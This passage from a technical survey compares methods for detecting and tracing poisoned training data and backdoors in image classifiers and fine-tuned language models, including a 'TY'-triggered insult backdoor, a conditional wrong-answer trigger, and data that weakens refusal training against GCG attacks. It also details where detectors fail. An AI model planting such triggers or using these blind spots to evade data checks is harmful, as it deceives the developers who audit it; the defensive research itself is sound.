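| SAGE | Neither | CIFAR-10, attacks without triggers | 1% | 96–100% | 0.6–1.0% |
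| TraceGuard | Neither | Images with text, 19 attack settings | Varies by attack | 90–100%, average 98.4% | 0–16%, average 5.4% |

In the first three rows, the percentages of clean examples removed are calculated from the published precision, F1 scores or counts. The methods were tested against different attacks on different data, so the table can't show which is best.

### Setting a cut-off without knowing the poison rate

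The simplest rule removes a fixed share of the data, but the right share depends on how many poisons there are. When Li, Xiao and colleagues made TraceGuard always remove 5%, five attacks still succeeded 59% to 100% of the time. With its normal rule, none of the five succeeded more than 3.2% of the time.

GradSentry fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and sets its cut-off at the lowest point between the peaks for clean and poisoned examples. If there aren't two clear peaks, it uses a cut-off of 0.7. The best cut-off was about 0.70 for some language models and 0.80 for others, so that default may suit a new model poorly. On datasets with no poisons, GradSentry still removed 2.8% of the examples on average, and 10.6% on WebQA.

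TraceGuard uses agreement between rankings. It combines its measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in their top 10%. It then takes the ranking that agrees best with the others and tries removing different shares $p$, from 1% to 70%. For each share, the contrast $c$ is the average count among the removed examples minus the average count among the rest. The method chooses the share with the largest value of $p(c-2)$, as long as $c$ is at least 1. In an invented dataset with about 5% poisons, this might give:

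| Share removed | Average count, removed | Average count, kept | Contrast | $p(c-2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.2 | 0.46 | 3.74 | 0.017 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 0.32 | 3.68 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.28 | 2.22 | 0.022 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.150 |

The 1% cut has the highest contrast but misses most of the poisons. Multiplying by $p$ favors the 5% cut, and subtracting 2 keeps the method from removing ever larger, mostly clean sets. TraceGuard then checks whether it can find a better set to remove by using a rare phrase that recurs in the selected set or a sharp drop in one of the measures.

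The rule adapts well to large attacks. When BadCLIP++, an attack on models such as CLIP, poisoned 20% of the data, the rule reduced the attack's success rate to 4%, while removing a fixed 5% of the data left it at 97.6%. But the rule missed the poisons at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%, because they didn't rank near the top, which changing the cut-off can't fix. TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of the data in poison-free datasets from a single source and 20% in a poison-free mixture of sources.

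A developer who has trusted data from the same source can choose a cut-off by its false alarm rate. Suppose a cut-off flags 50 of 5,000 trusted examples, or 1%. It should then flag about 500 examples in a clean dataset of 50,000. If it flags 900, there may be around 400 poisons. If it flags 550, the extra 50 are weak evidence of poisoning, because the trusted set could easily have had 43 or 57 flags by chance, which would put the expected number between 430 and 570. The trusted data must also be clean. Han and colleagues cite tests in which five defenses of this kind failed when less than 1% of their trusted set was poisoned.

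### What a clean result does not prove

If a detector finds nothing, the data may be clean, or it may contain an attack that doesn't fit the detector's assumption. A developer can test this to some extent by planting a harmless backdoor and checking whether the detector finds it. Success is evidence only that the detector can find similar backdoors, so one that finds a backdoor triggered by a stamped grid may still miss one triggered by hats.

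Inspecting a random sample cannot rule out a small number of poisons. If an inspector checks 3,000 of 50,000 examples and finds no poisons, the 95% upper confidence limit on the poison rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is 50 poisons in the full dataset. This assumes that the inspector recognizes every poison. If inspectors miss 86% of them, as in the study of professional annotators, the limit rises to about 350 poisons.

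Removing most of the poisons may not stop the attack. TraceGuard found 91% of the poisons in ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that alters only the text, but the attack's success rate after retraining was 94%, slightly higher than before. In a separate test, removing only the poisons TraceGuard had found left the success rate at 79%, while removing all the poisons reduced it to 1.6%.

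## Tracing a classifier's wrong prediction to the poisons behind it

Once an attack has worked, a developer has an affected test input, on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The searches in the previous section had no such input, so they looked for anything unusual. With one, the developer can look for the training examples that led to a particular wrong answer, after first establishing that the answer came from an attack.

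### Getting an affected test input

Affected inputs usually come from incidents or deliberate testing. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) mention an access system that gives an unknown user administrator rights and a model that mistakes a stop sign for a minimum-speed sign. But even without an attacker, a classifier with 92% accuracy gets 800 of 10,000 test images wrong. Tracing one of those mistakes still produces a list of influential training examples, and a developer who deletes them loses good data.

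*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for federated learning, in which many participants train one model together without pooling their data. The method therefore scores participants instead of examples. It measures each participant's influence on the wrong prediction and on an image of random noise paired with the same wrong label. This helps distinguish attackers, who mostly influence the wrong prediction, from participants with many ordinary examples of that class, who influence both. If every suspicious group influences both to a similar degree, the method treats the error as an ordinary mistake.

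The test correctly classified 96% of 50 attacked inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary mistakes. In practice, ordinary mistakes are far more common than attacked inputs. If 10 of 1,000 errors came from an attack, the test would flag about 10 attacked inputs and 20 ordinary mistakes, so a developer should look at each flagged input before tracing it.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's FIT procedure looks for affected inputs that nobody has reported. An attacker who adds only a few poisons needs them to influence the target strongly. By contrast, many training examples influence an ordinary test input weakly, and very few do so strongly.

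1. Pair each test input with the label that the model predicts, and score every training example's influence on that prediction. FIT uses GAS, the normalized form of TracIn.
2. Subtract the median score and divide by a measure of spread. This gives every training example an anomaly score for that test input.
3. Give the test input its $\kappa$-th largest anomaly score, where $\kappa$ is a small number such as 10.
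4. Rank the test inputs by this number and examine them from the top.

The measure of spread is roughly the 25th percentile of the differences between all pairs of scores, rescaled to equal the standard deviation when scores are normally distributed. The mean and standard deviation would work less well because the poisons' high scores would raise both.

Suppose $\kappa$ is 10. An ordinary photograph has three near copies in the training set, with anomaly scores of 12, 9 and 8, but its tenth-largest score is 4. A photograph with a trigger has 100 poisons in the training set, each scoring about 7, so its tenth-largest score is about 7. FIT ranks the triggered photograph higher, although the ordinary one has the highest single score.

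FIT ranked the affected inputs almost perfectly for three of the four attacks tested. In the fourth, each attack targeted a single photograph. The mean reciprocal rank of the targeted photograph was above 0.8, so it must have ranked first in at least 60% of trials. FIT is likely to miss attacks with fewer than $\kappa$ poisons. It may also fail when poisons make up about 10% of the data, because they are then too common to be outliers. Scoring the whole training set for every test input also takes a lot of computation. One shortcut is to rank the inputs using only the final checkpoint, then use all the checkpoints for the top 10%.

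*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead tests whether examples that the developer trusts can account for a prediction, which doesn't require the training data. The detector makes many small random changes to the model's parameters, staying close to the trained values. After each change, it records the loss on the test input, using the predicted label as the target, and the loss on each trusted example. If the model classifies a clean airplane image by the usual features, the loss on that image should rise and fall with the losses on trusted airplanes. If a trigger caused the "airplane" prediction, the correlation should be weaker. For image classifiers, the detector averages the correlations within each trusted class and flags the input as suspicious if the highest average is low.

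This is closely related to influence functions. For small parameter changes, the covariance between the losses on two examples $z$ and $z'$ is approximately

$$\nabla\ell(z)^{\top}\,(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z'),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss on trusted data, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the parameters can move. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to depend on parameter directions in which the trusted loss is nearly flat, since otherwise it would damage accuracy on clean inputs. Moving the parameters in those directions changes the loss on a triggered input but hardly affects the trusted examples.

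In tests on image classifiers with seven attacks and four datasets, the detector averaged 0.93 on a rating from 0 to 1 that rewards stopping attacks and penalizes lost accuracy. The next best method averaged 0.83. Preliminary tests suggest that the detector also flags inputs unlike the training data and inputs altered to fool a clean model. Poisons don't cause those errors, so a flagged input is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the training data is at fault.

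A search for poisoned training examples can start from a known poison or from the test image that the model misclassifies. Li, Li and colleagues compared the two on Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that adds a faint pattern to training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. On CIFAR-10, starting from a known poison found only 8.4% of the poisons, and the attack still worked after retraining. Starting from the test image found 19.4%, which was enough to stop the attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, starting from a known poison found more of the poisons than starting from the test image (84.0% against 62.4%), and both stopped the attack. The poisons in this attack jointly affect the chosen test image but need not influence one another much.

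### Removing examples until the prediction changes

GAS avoids the low-loss penalty by comparing gradient directions across several checkpoints. Hammoudeh and Lowd use it to trace and remove poisons as follows.

1. During training, save checkpoints and their learning rates.
2. Pair the affected input with the wrong label that the model gave it, and calculate every training example's GAS score from the saved checkpoints.
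3. Convert the results to anomaly scores, as in FIT, and remove the examples above a high cut-off.
4. Retrain from the original starting parameters. If the model still gives the affected input the wrong label, recompute the scores, perhaps lower the cut-off, and remove more.

The developer doesn't need to know how many poisons there are, because removal stops when the prediction changes. A high initial cut-off protects more clean data but may require more retraining.

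Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the procedure on four attacks, each time starting from one randomly chosen affected input.

| Attack | Share poisoned | Attack success before | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, burst of noise as trigger | 1% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Photographs, altered pixels or faint noise as trigger | 1.5% | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Film reviews, altered words, one target | 0.07% | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
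| Photographs, clean-label, one target | 0.2% | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The procedure removed little clean data. In the photograph attack that used a trigger, it removed about 131 of 150 poisons and 50 of the 9,850 clean images, so roughly 72% of the images it removed were poisons. In the film reviews, where only 50 of more than 67,000 examples were poisons, it removed nearly all the poisons and about 13 clean reviews. Test accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 percentage points. None of these attackers tried to evade GAS.

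The percentages were measured when removal stopped, so they are not recall at a fixed cut-off. In the clean-label attack, removing about two-thirds of the poisons changed the prediction, and the procedure left the rest in the data. The remaining poisons matter less when the attack has a single target than when it is a backdoor, which can also affect inputs the developer didn't check. After removal, the trigger still worked on 4.7% of the spoken digits and 11.9% of the photographs. Normalizing each layer separately removed more poisons, which reduced the figure for photographs to 6.7%, but it also removed 0.73% of the clean images instead of 0.50%. If a developer knows the trigger, it makes sense to test it on many inputs before deciding that the removal is complete.

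### Eliminating innocent clusters

Poison Forensics, which Shawn Shan and colleagues introduced in 2022, works by elimination. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, describe its main steps:

1. Treat the training examples as possible poisons and cluster them by their gradients.
2. For each cluster, adjust the model to approximate what it would be like without those examples.
3. If the adjusted model still makes the wrong prediction on the affected input, treat the cluster as innocent and discard it from the list of suspects.
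4. Cluster the remaining suspects again, and continue until no more clusters can be discarded.

Testing whole clusters reduces the problem of group effects, but only if the poisons end up in the same cluster. Suppose the clustering splits the 100 identical poisons from the earlier example into two groups of 50. Removing either group lowers the model's output only from 0.95 to 0.905, so an exact test would not flag either group.

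Rose and colleagues show the same failure when the data comes from several contributors. In an idealized setting, exact removal of one contributor's data failed badly at tracing the attack when as few as two contributors had copies of the poisons. Poison Forensics uses an approximation that differs considerably from exact removal, so it may not fail in exactly the same cases. GAS avoids this problem because, like TracIn, it credits each copy.

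### When the attacker targets a large class

GAS and Poison Forensics can both flag clean examples that carry the attacker's chosen label. If an attacker makes a model classify a triggered truck as a car, the poisons and thousands of clean car images all push the model toward "car". Jia and colleagues tested this on about 20,400 CIFAR-10 images divided very unevenly among the classes. They put a trigger in 10% of the images and chose one of the larger classes as the target label.

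Poison Forensics and an adapted version of GAS both found every poison, but they also flagged 18.9% and 19.1% of the clean images, respectively. Each flagged about 3,500 clean images along with the 2,040 poisons, so only 37% of the flagged images were poisoned.

The solution that Jia and colleagues propose is the same second input that they use to recognize ordinary mistakes. They score each training image once on the affected input and once on a noise image with the same label. The scores might look like this:

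| Training image | Influence on affected input | Influence on noise image |
|---|---|---|
| Poison labeled "car" | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Real car | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Real frog | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The first column hardly separates the poison from the real car. Using both columns, the method clusters the images and flags groups with a positive score on the affected input and a comparatively low score on the noise image. It missed 0.5% of the poisons and flagged 0.8% of the clean images. When a real image with the target label replaced the noise image, it missed no poisons and flagged 0.2% of the clean images.

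However, the comparison may be unfair to GAS. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that FIT usually worked better when it calculated anomaly scores only among training examples with the predicted label, so real cars would be compared with other cars. Jia and colleagues instead describe a cut-off for their version of GAS that is based on outliers in the whole training set, which makes a large class of real cars more likely to stand out.

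### Looking for a drop in influence

Δ-Influence also compares an affected input with a second input, but it creates the second one by altering the first. It uses EK-FAC influence functions, so it needs the final model and the training data but no earlier checkpoints.

1. Compute the influence of every training example on the affected input, paired with the wrong label that the model predicted.
2. Make several altered copies of the input. Give each copy a random label and change the image with a standard transformation, such as a blur, a rotation or a shift in color.
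3. Compute every training example's influence on each copy and subtract its original influence.
4. Count the copies on which the influence fell by more than a set amount, and flag the training example if that happened on all or nearly all of them.

Because the poisons support the wrong label, their influence should fall when the copy has a different label. Li, Li and colleagues call this influence collapse. A clean example's influence may fall on some copies but will often rise or stay the same on others. Suppose the required drop is more than 1, and a training example can fall short on one of five copies:

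| Training image | Change in influence on five copies | Large drops | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | −6, −9, −4, −7, −5 | 5 | Yes |
| First clean image | −8, 2, −3, 1, 0 | 2 | No |
| Second clean image | −2, −3, 0, −2, −4 | 4 | Yes |

The first clean image has a larger drop than most of the poison's, but the drop is not consistent. Using several random labels probably helps because each new label also changes the influence of clean examples from that class, while only the loss of the attacker's label is common to every copy. The second clean image is a false alarm, which could happen with a real example of the attacker's target class.

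Anyone implementing the method should again check the sign. The paper's influence formula begins with a minus sign, which would turn the drop that Li, Li and colleagues describe into a rise for an example that supports the wrong label.

### Comparing six detectors

Li, Li and colleagues tested Δ-Influence on a ResNet18 with three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: the BadNets patch, a frequency trigger and Witches' Brew. The frequency trigger is a faint pattern that covers the whole image, and its designers made it hard to detect by eye or by analyzing the image's frequencies. Each attack used 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and 125 on CIFAR-100, except that BadNets needed 350 on CIFAR-100.

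Two of the other detectors, EK-FAC and TRAK, are attribution methods. Two more, spectral signatures and activation clustering, use the network's features. The last is a classifier that detects signs of a trigger in an image's frequencies. Each cell gives recall, then precision, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, frequency | CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10, BadNets | CIFAR-100, frequency | CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | CIFAR-100, BadNets |
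|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 88.3 / 1.3 | 96.8 / 1.4 | 88.3 / 3.6 | 78.4 / 0.5 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 82.6 / 1.3 |
| Activation clustering | 99.1 / 2.2 | 93.4 / 2.1 | 94.9 / 2.2 | 100 / 0.6 | 55.2 / 0.3 | 96.3 / 1.6 |
| Frequency detector | 3.2 / 0.4 | 93.6 / 10.2 | 72.3 / 8.0 | 2.4 / 0.1 | 78.4 / 1.8 | 85.7 / 5.3 |
| TRAK | 70.6 / 1.4 | 49.8 / 1.0 | 93.6 / 1.9 | 96.8 / 0.5 | 48.0 / 0.2 | 100 / 1.4 |
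| EK-FAC | 100 / 2.9 | 17.4 / 0.8 | 67.1 / 2.8 | 96.8 / 0.9 | 47.2 / 0.4 | 70.0 / 3.2 |
| Δ-Influence | 100 / 13.3 | 19.4 / 3.3 | 99.1 / 17.6 | 100 / 2.9 | 62.4 / 2.1 | 96.9 / 37.3 |

Retraining without the images that Δ-Influence flagged reduced the attack success rate to below 5% in all six settings. The next best methods, EK-FAC and activation clustering, achieved this in three.

Precision is low throughout. On CIFAR-100 with the frequency trigger, Δ-Influence found all 125 poisons at a precision of 2.9%, so it flagged about 4,300 of the 50,000 images. Nearly 4,200 of those were clean, or 8.4% of the clean data. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so most of these clean images must come from outside the target class. Retraining without the 4,300 flagged images is practical, but a person checking them by hand would find one poison in every 34 images. EK-FAC flagged about 13,000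 images, and activation clustering about 21,000.

The two standard attribution methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than chance in some settings. Poisons made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, so selecting images at random would average 1% precision. On Witches' Brew, TRAK's precision was 1.0% and EK-FAC's was 0.8%. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, the source of the CIFAR-10 corner-grid example, also reports that influence baselines retrieved backdoor poisons poorly.

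On CIFAR-10 with Witches' Brew, the frequency detector outperformed Δ-Influence, with much higher recall (93.6% against 19.4%) and about three times the precision. Δ-Influence found only 97 of the 500 poisons, and its AUROC was 0.38, which is worse than chance. Removing the examples it flagged still stopped the attack, apparently because only a few of the poisons caused most of the harm. In the other five settings, Δ-Influence's AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than EK-FAC's. Because the poisons are so rare, even a modest improvement in the ranking can remove thousands of false alarms.

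Li, Li and colleagues also changed only the label or only the image to find out which alteration matters. Each cell again gives recall and precision.

| Alteration | CIFAR-10, frequency | CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10, BadNets | CIFAR-100, frequency | CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | CIFAR-100, BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 100 / 6.3 | 24.2 / 1.2 | 97.5 / 4.0 | 100 / 1.1 | 73.6 / 0.8 | 99.1 / 3.1 |
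| Image only | 26.4 / 28.9 | 13.2 / 2.7 | 68.9 / 14.4 | 62.4 / 0.6 | 40.8 / 0.3 | 50.6 / 7.6 |

Changing only the label finds about as many poisons as the full method, or slightly more, but also changing the image makes detection 2 to 12 times as precise. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that changing only the image misses poisons but avoids flagging clean data. That holds in four settings, but in the other two (the frequency trigger and Witches' Brew on CIFAR-100), changing only the image is even less precise than changing only the label.

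This comparison did not include GAS. Its precision was much higher in Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, but those tests used different attacks and often simpler tasks, such as telling two kinds of photographs apart. A developer who saved checkpoints could reasonably try GAS first. For a developer who has only the final model and its training data, Δ-Influence is the best choice among the methods described here.

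### Setting the threshold without known poisons

Δ-Influence has two settings, the required drop and the number of copies on which an example can fall short of it. Li, Li and colleagues chose the settings for each detector with a small validation set, balancing detection accuracy against false positives. Calculating those figures requires knowing which validation examples were poisoned, although they don't say outright that they knew. Their results therefore probably overstate how well a developer with one affected input and no known poisons would do. The other detectors had the same advantage, so the comparison between methods is less affected.

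They say that requiring a drop of any size, and allowing one exception, usually works well as a starting point. But they don't report separate results for these defaults, so it is unclear how much lower precision would be without tuning.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's stopping rule offers a way around this. The developer could start with the strictest threshold, remove the flagged examples, retrain, and check the affected input. If the prediction is still wrong, they can loosen the threshold and repeat. Li, Li and colleagues searched over only five values for the required drop, so with the other setting fixed, this would take at most five retrainings. None of the work described here tested this combination, and fixing one input still doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

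### Using several affected inputs

A backdoor works on many inputs, so a developer who has found one affected input can often find more. The poisons should influence all of these inputs, while a clean example that influences one by coincidence is unlikely to influence all the others.

Li, Li and colleagues tested this on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, with 858 BadNets poisons or 300 frequency-trigger poisons. For Δ-Influence and a version of EK-FAC they call "boosted", they kept only training examples that passed the threshold on enough of the affected inputs. The table gives precision; recall was at least 97% in every case.

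| Attack and method | 1 input | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, EK-FAC | 22.1% | 25.9% | 26.6% |
| BadNets, EK-FAC boosted | | 34.2% | 48.9% |
| BadNets, Δ-Influence | 49.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Frequency trigger, EK-FAC | 10.5% | 12.8% | 12.9% |
| Frequency trigger, EK-FAC boosted | | 21.8% | 24.2% |
| Frequency trigger, Δ-Influence | 25.8% | 27.5% | 28.7% |

For Δ-Influence on BadNets, using five affected inputs cut the number of clean images flagged from about 890 to 430, and using ten hardly improved on that. On the frequency trigger, even ten inputs helped only a little. Agreement between inputs helped EK-FAC more. With ten affected inputs, boosted EK-FAC was about as precise as Δ-Influence with one. Altering a single input several times therefore seems to be a fairly good substitute for having several real ones. This is most useful against attacks such as Witches'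 Brew, which have only one affected input to find.

### Tracing poisons to the people who supplied them

When data comes from several contributors, a developer may also want to know which of them supplied the poisons. Averaging influence scores over each contributor's data can hide the attacker. Suppose a contributor supplies 5,000 examples. Five are poisons with GAS scores of 0.9, and the other examples' scores average zero. The contributor's average is then only 0.0009. Rose and colleagues' method, UTrace, instead averages each contributor's $k$ highest scores. With $k = 5$, this contributor scores 0.9.

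The best $k$ depends on the task and the network. If $k$ is very small, one unusual but harmless example can make its contributor look guilty, and if $k$ is too large, a few poisons are again hidden by the average.

Contributors may have deleted their data by the time anyone discovers an attack, so UTrace computes the training gradients in advance and stores them. A ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, so storing the full gradient for each of 50,000 examples at five checkpoints would take roughly 11 terabytes. To save space, UTrace uses only the last layer or two and compresses each gradient with a random projection that approximately preserves dot products. With 1,000 numbers per gradient, storage falls to about one gigabyte. Rose and colleagues report that using only the last layers usually makes tracing only slightly less accurate.

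## Tracing bad behavior in a fine-tuned language model

An image classifier's mistake is a single wrong label, but a language model's bad response may be perhaps a hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and most of them may be ordinary. Before computing influence, a developer has to measure the bad behavior as a single number, and a poor choice of measure can hide the training examples responsible.

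### Choosing what to score

For a prompt $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the usual choice is the response loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the tokens:

$$L(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A narrower choice is the logit of one important token, such as the "A" in "The answer is A", or the margin between that logit and the highest logit of any competing answer. For a broad trait such as malice, a developer can measure how strongly the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) point in a direction associated with the trait. In each case, the gradient of the chosen number replaces the test gradient in the influence function or TracIn.

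The response loss can bury the bad part of a response under ordinary wording. Suppose a backdoored model writes a 50-token response that includes a three-token insult. A poison of the same length shares only the insult with it. A clean example, also 50 tokens long, shares five ordinary tokens, perhaps an opening phrase. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all token gradients have the same length, with shared tokens having identical gradients and all other pairs being perpendicular. The cosine similarities are then:

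| What is scored in the response | Similarity to poison | Similarity to clean example |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Only the insult | 0.24 | 0 |

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) traced a response that recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy rules. Ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences among the top topics. The paper also cites Akyürek and colleagues (2022), who found that a simple keyword search could match or beat influence methods at tracing facts to training data.

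*Where Did It Go Wrong?* reports that shorter responses tend to have gradients with larger norms, because a training example's gradient is an average over its tokens. Scoring examples by dot product therefore favors short ones, whatever they contain.

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a language model, on 5,000 school science questions. Each response gave an explanation and then an answer. They changed the answer to a wrong one in 500 examples and replaced the explanation with one from a different question in another 500. For finding the wrong answers, the answer logit and margin had AUPRCs of 0.64 to 0.94, while the loss on the explanation alone had AUPRCs of 0.11 to 0.13, close to chance. The explanation loss was better for finding the mismatched explanations. With a plain gradient product, its AUPRC was 0.596, compared with 0.242 for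 the answer margin. A developer therefore has to decide which part of a bad response is wrong before tracing it.

### A backdoor with one trigger word

RepT, the method that *Where Did It Go Wrong?* introduced in 2025, uses the model's activations instead of gradients with respect to its parameters. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer. RepT looks for the one whose activations differ most from those of the layer before it, and uses the last layer if none stands out.
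2. For each example, record the activations at the last token of the prompt. These summarize what the model has read.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response. This gives the direction in which the activations would have to change to make the response more likely.
4. Join the two lists of numbers into one, and rank the training examples by its cosine similarity to the list for the bad response.

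The backdoor test used 5,000 instruction examples, 5% of them poisoned to plant the "TY" backdoor mentioned earlier. Three language models fine-tuned on this data showed the backdoor behavior on more than 99% of prompts containing the trigger. Seven gradient-based methods, including influence functions and TracIn, had AUPRCs between 0.038 and 0.113, where chance is about 0.05. RepT had an AUPRC of 1.000 on all three models.

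RepT was also fast. After the experimenters fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-2-7B on a mixture containing harmful examples, RepT took 0.43 hours to trace the harmful examples. LESS, one of the better gradient methods, took 140 hours and was much less accurate.

However, this backdoor was easy to find without RepT. Every training prompt that began with "TY" was a poison, so someone who noticed the prefix could have found all 250 with a text search. Both sample poisons printed in the paper also contain the same insult, "You are stupid!" RepT only had to detect the similarity between the poisons.

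The paper's other two tests have a similar weakness. In one, RepT had to find 250 harmful requests among ordinary instructions. In the other, it had to find 100 false statements about silver or Canada among 900 randomly chosen examples. It scored at least 0.93 in every case, but you could have identified most of the bad examples from the subject of the prompt. A harder test would have included many correct statements about silver.

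It is also unclear which half of the RepT signature, the activations or the gradient, detected the backdoor. When two vectors are joined, the one with the larger magnitude has more effect on the similarity. If the activations had ten times the magnitude of the gradient, the gradient could contribute only about 1% of the similarity. In the search for harmful requests, the two halves together did better than either alone, so both carried some information. The paper does not describe the same comparison for the backdoor.

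The gradient methods still failed on an easy problem, perhaps partly because they averaged gradients over the whole response, and the insult was only a small part of it. They did better on the false statements, where the best of them reached 0.54 to 0.75. Those responses were often a single sentence, so the wrong word made up more of the text. Gradient magnitude can't be the whole explanation, because LESS compares only gradient directions and still scored at most 0.113 on the backdoor.

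### A trigger that is sometimes harmless

Li and colleagues made the problem harder by including good examples with the same trigger. Every prompt in their data began with a context line, either "Review Set" or "Practice Set" followed by a Greek letter. Some prompts also ended with a note that a "calibration protocol" was active. The note triggered a wrong answer only in Review Set prompts.

| Training examples | Context | Trigger | Answer |
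|---|---|---|---|
| 500 poisons | Review Set | Yes | Wrong |
| 500 harmless examples | Practice Set | Yes | Correct |
| 4,000 clean examples | Half of each | No | Correct |

A text search for the trigger would find 1,000 examples, half of them harmless. The explanations don't help identify the poisoned half either, because the poisoned examples keep the correct explanation and change only the final answer.

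TracIn gave the best results, but they depended on what it scored. The table shows what happened when Li and colleagues removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained Qwen3-8B. Attack success was 80.9% before removal.

| What TracIn scored | AUPRC | Poisons removed | Harmless trigger examples removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response loss | 0.481 | 50% | 2.9% | 56.3% |
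| Explanation loss | 0.104 | 11% | 11.8% | 79.5% |
| Answer logit | 0.872 | 84% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| Answer margin | 0.782 | 75% | 0.2% | 5.1% |

Removing all 500 known poisons reduced attack success to 5.0%, so the answer logit and margin worked about as well as possible, even though they left up to a quarter of the poisons in the data. One likely reason is that the 500 harmless trigger examples also remained, and they trained the model to answer correctly when the trigger appeared.

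The response loss did worse on average and varied widely between training runs. This is probably because the low-loss penalty also applies to individual tokens, so once the model has learned the wrong answer, the less predictable words in the explanation contribute more to the gradient than the answer does. The logit avoids this because its gradient does not shrink as the answer becomes more probable.

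Scoring the answer logit was not enough by itself. A plain gradient product that used the answer logit at a single point scored only 0.221, and TRAK and LESS scored 0.193 and 0.183. TracIn probably did better because it also uses earlier checkpoints.

The traced input also has to include both the trigger and the wrong answer. TracIn's AUPRC fell from 0.872 to 0.061 when Li and colleagues paired the triggered prompt with the correct answer, and to 0.308 when they paired the wrong answer with a prompt that lacked the trigger. A developer who knows only that the model sometimes answers incorrectly, and traces a similar prompt without the trigger, would therefore miss most of the poisoned examples.

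Comparing activations alone gave an AUPRC of 0.492, with large differences between runs. The top 500 included 21% of the harmless trigger examples, about twice as many as a random selection would include. This method matched the trigger but did not reliably distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones.

This comparison did not include RepT. Its gradient half could in principle separate the two groups, but RepT computes that gradient at the first token of the response. In this data, every response begins with "Explanation" and the wrong answer comes at the end, so a developer would probably have to compute the gradient at the answer token instead.

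Some evidence suggests that this would work. In their wrong-answer test, which had no trigger, Li and colleagues weighted the similarity of activations by how well the training example's error signal matched the behavior under study, and the AUPRC rose from 0.100 to 0.984. The weighting worked in the middle layers, but the AUPRC fell to 0.320 in the last layer, which RepT uses by default when no other layer stands out.

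The results for the conditional backdoor were similar on Gemma-2-9B, where TracIn with the answer logit scored 0.855. On Llama-3.1-8B, TracIn scored 0.464 and plain activation similarity scored higher, at 0.626. Llama had learned the backdoor less well, with an attack success rate of 49%, so there was less behavior to trace.

### Data that weakens safety training

Even when no attacker has tampered with the data, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions may make a model trained to refuse dangerous requests easier to manipulate. In 2024, Luxi He and colleagues chose 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on a model fine-tuned on these examples, compared with 13% on one fine-tuned on 100 random examples.

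Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, applied this idea to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. The main obstacle was storing so many gradients. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, uses only the last four blocks of the network. It compresses each layer's gradient to a 32×32 matrix and approximates that matrix by the product of two vectors, $u$ and $v$. This takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The similarity between two examples is

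$$s(z,z') = \sum_{\ell} (u_\ell \cdot u'_\ell)\,(v_\ell\cdot v'_\ell),$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers. This equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients and needs no Hessian. Processing all of Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight graphics processors.

They compared every example with 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset and removed the 20% with the most similar gradients, about 188,000 examples. They then fine-tuned three small models on the rest and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

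| Model | All of Tulu 3 | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

The judge rated how safe each example was. Removing the examples it rated least safe hardly changed the results, which suggests that the damaging examples don't look unsafe. SimpleLoRIF also did better than random removal and He and colleagues' method, and the models mostly kept their other abilities. But 30% to 41% of attacks still succeeded after filtering.

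SimpleLoRIF works here more as a filter before training than as a way to trace an observed failure. The gradients came from Qwen 3 0.6B, which was not one of the fine-tuned models, and the unsafe responses came from an existing dataset. The scores are therefore reusable, and those computed in one hour helped three different models, but they can't show which examples caused a particular model's failure.

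A relatively high share of the removed examples contain Python error messages, arithmetic word problems, or simple requests for code. Reddy and colleagues raise the possibility that direct answers to direct requests may reinforce a habit of compliance. A developer could test this by removing just those examples and retraining.

### When all the examples look bad

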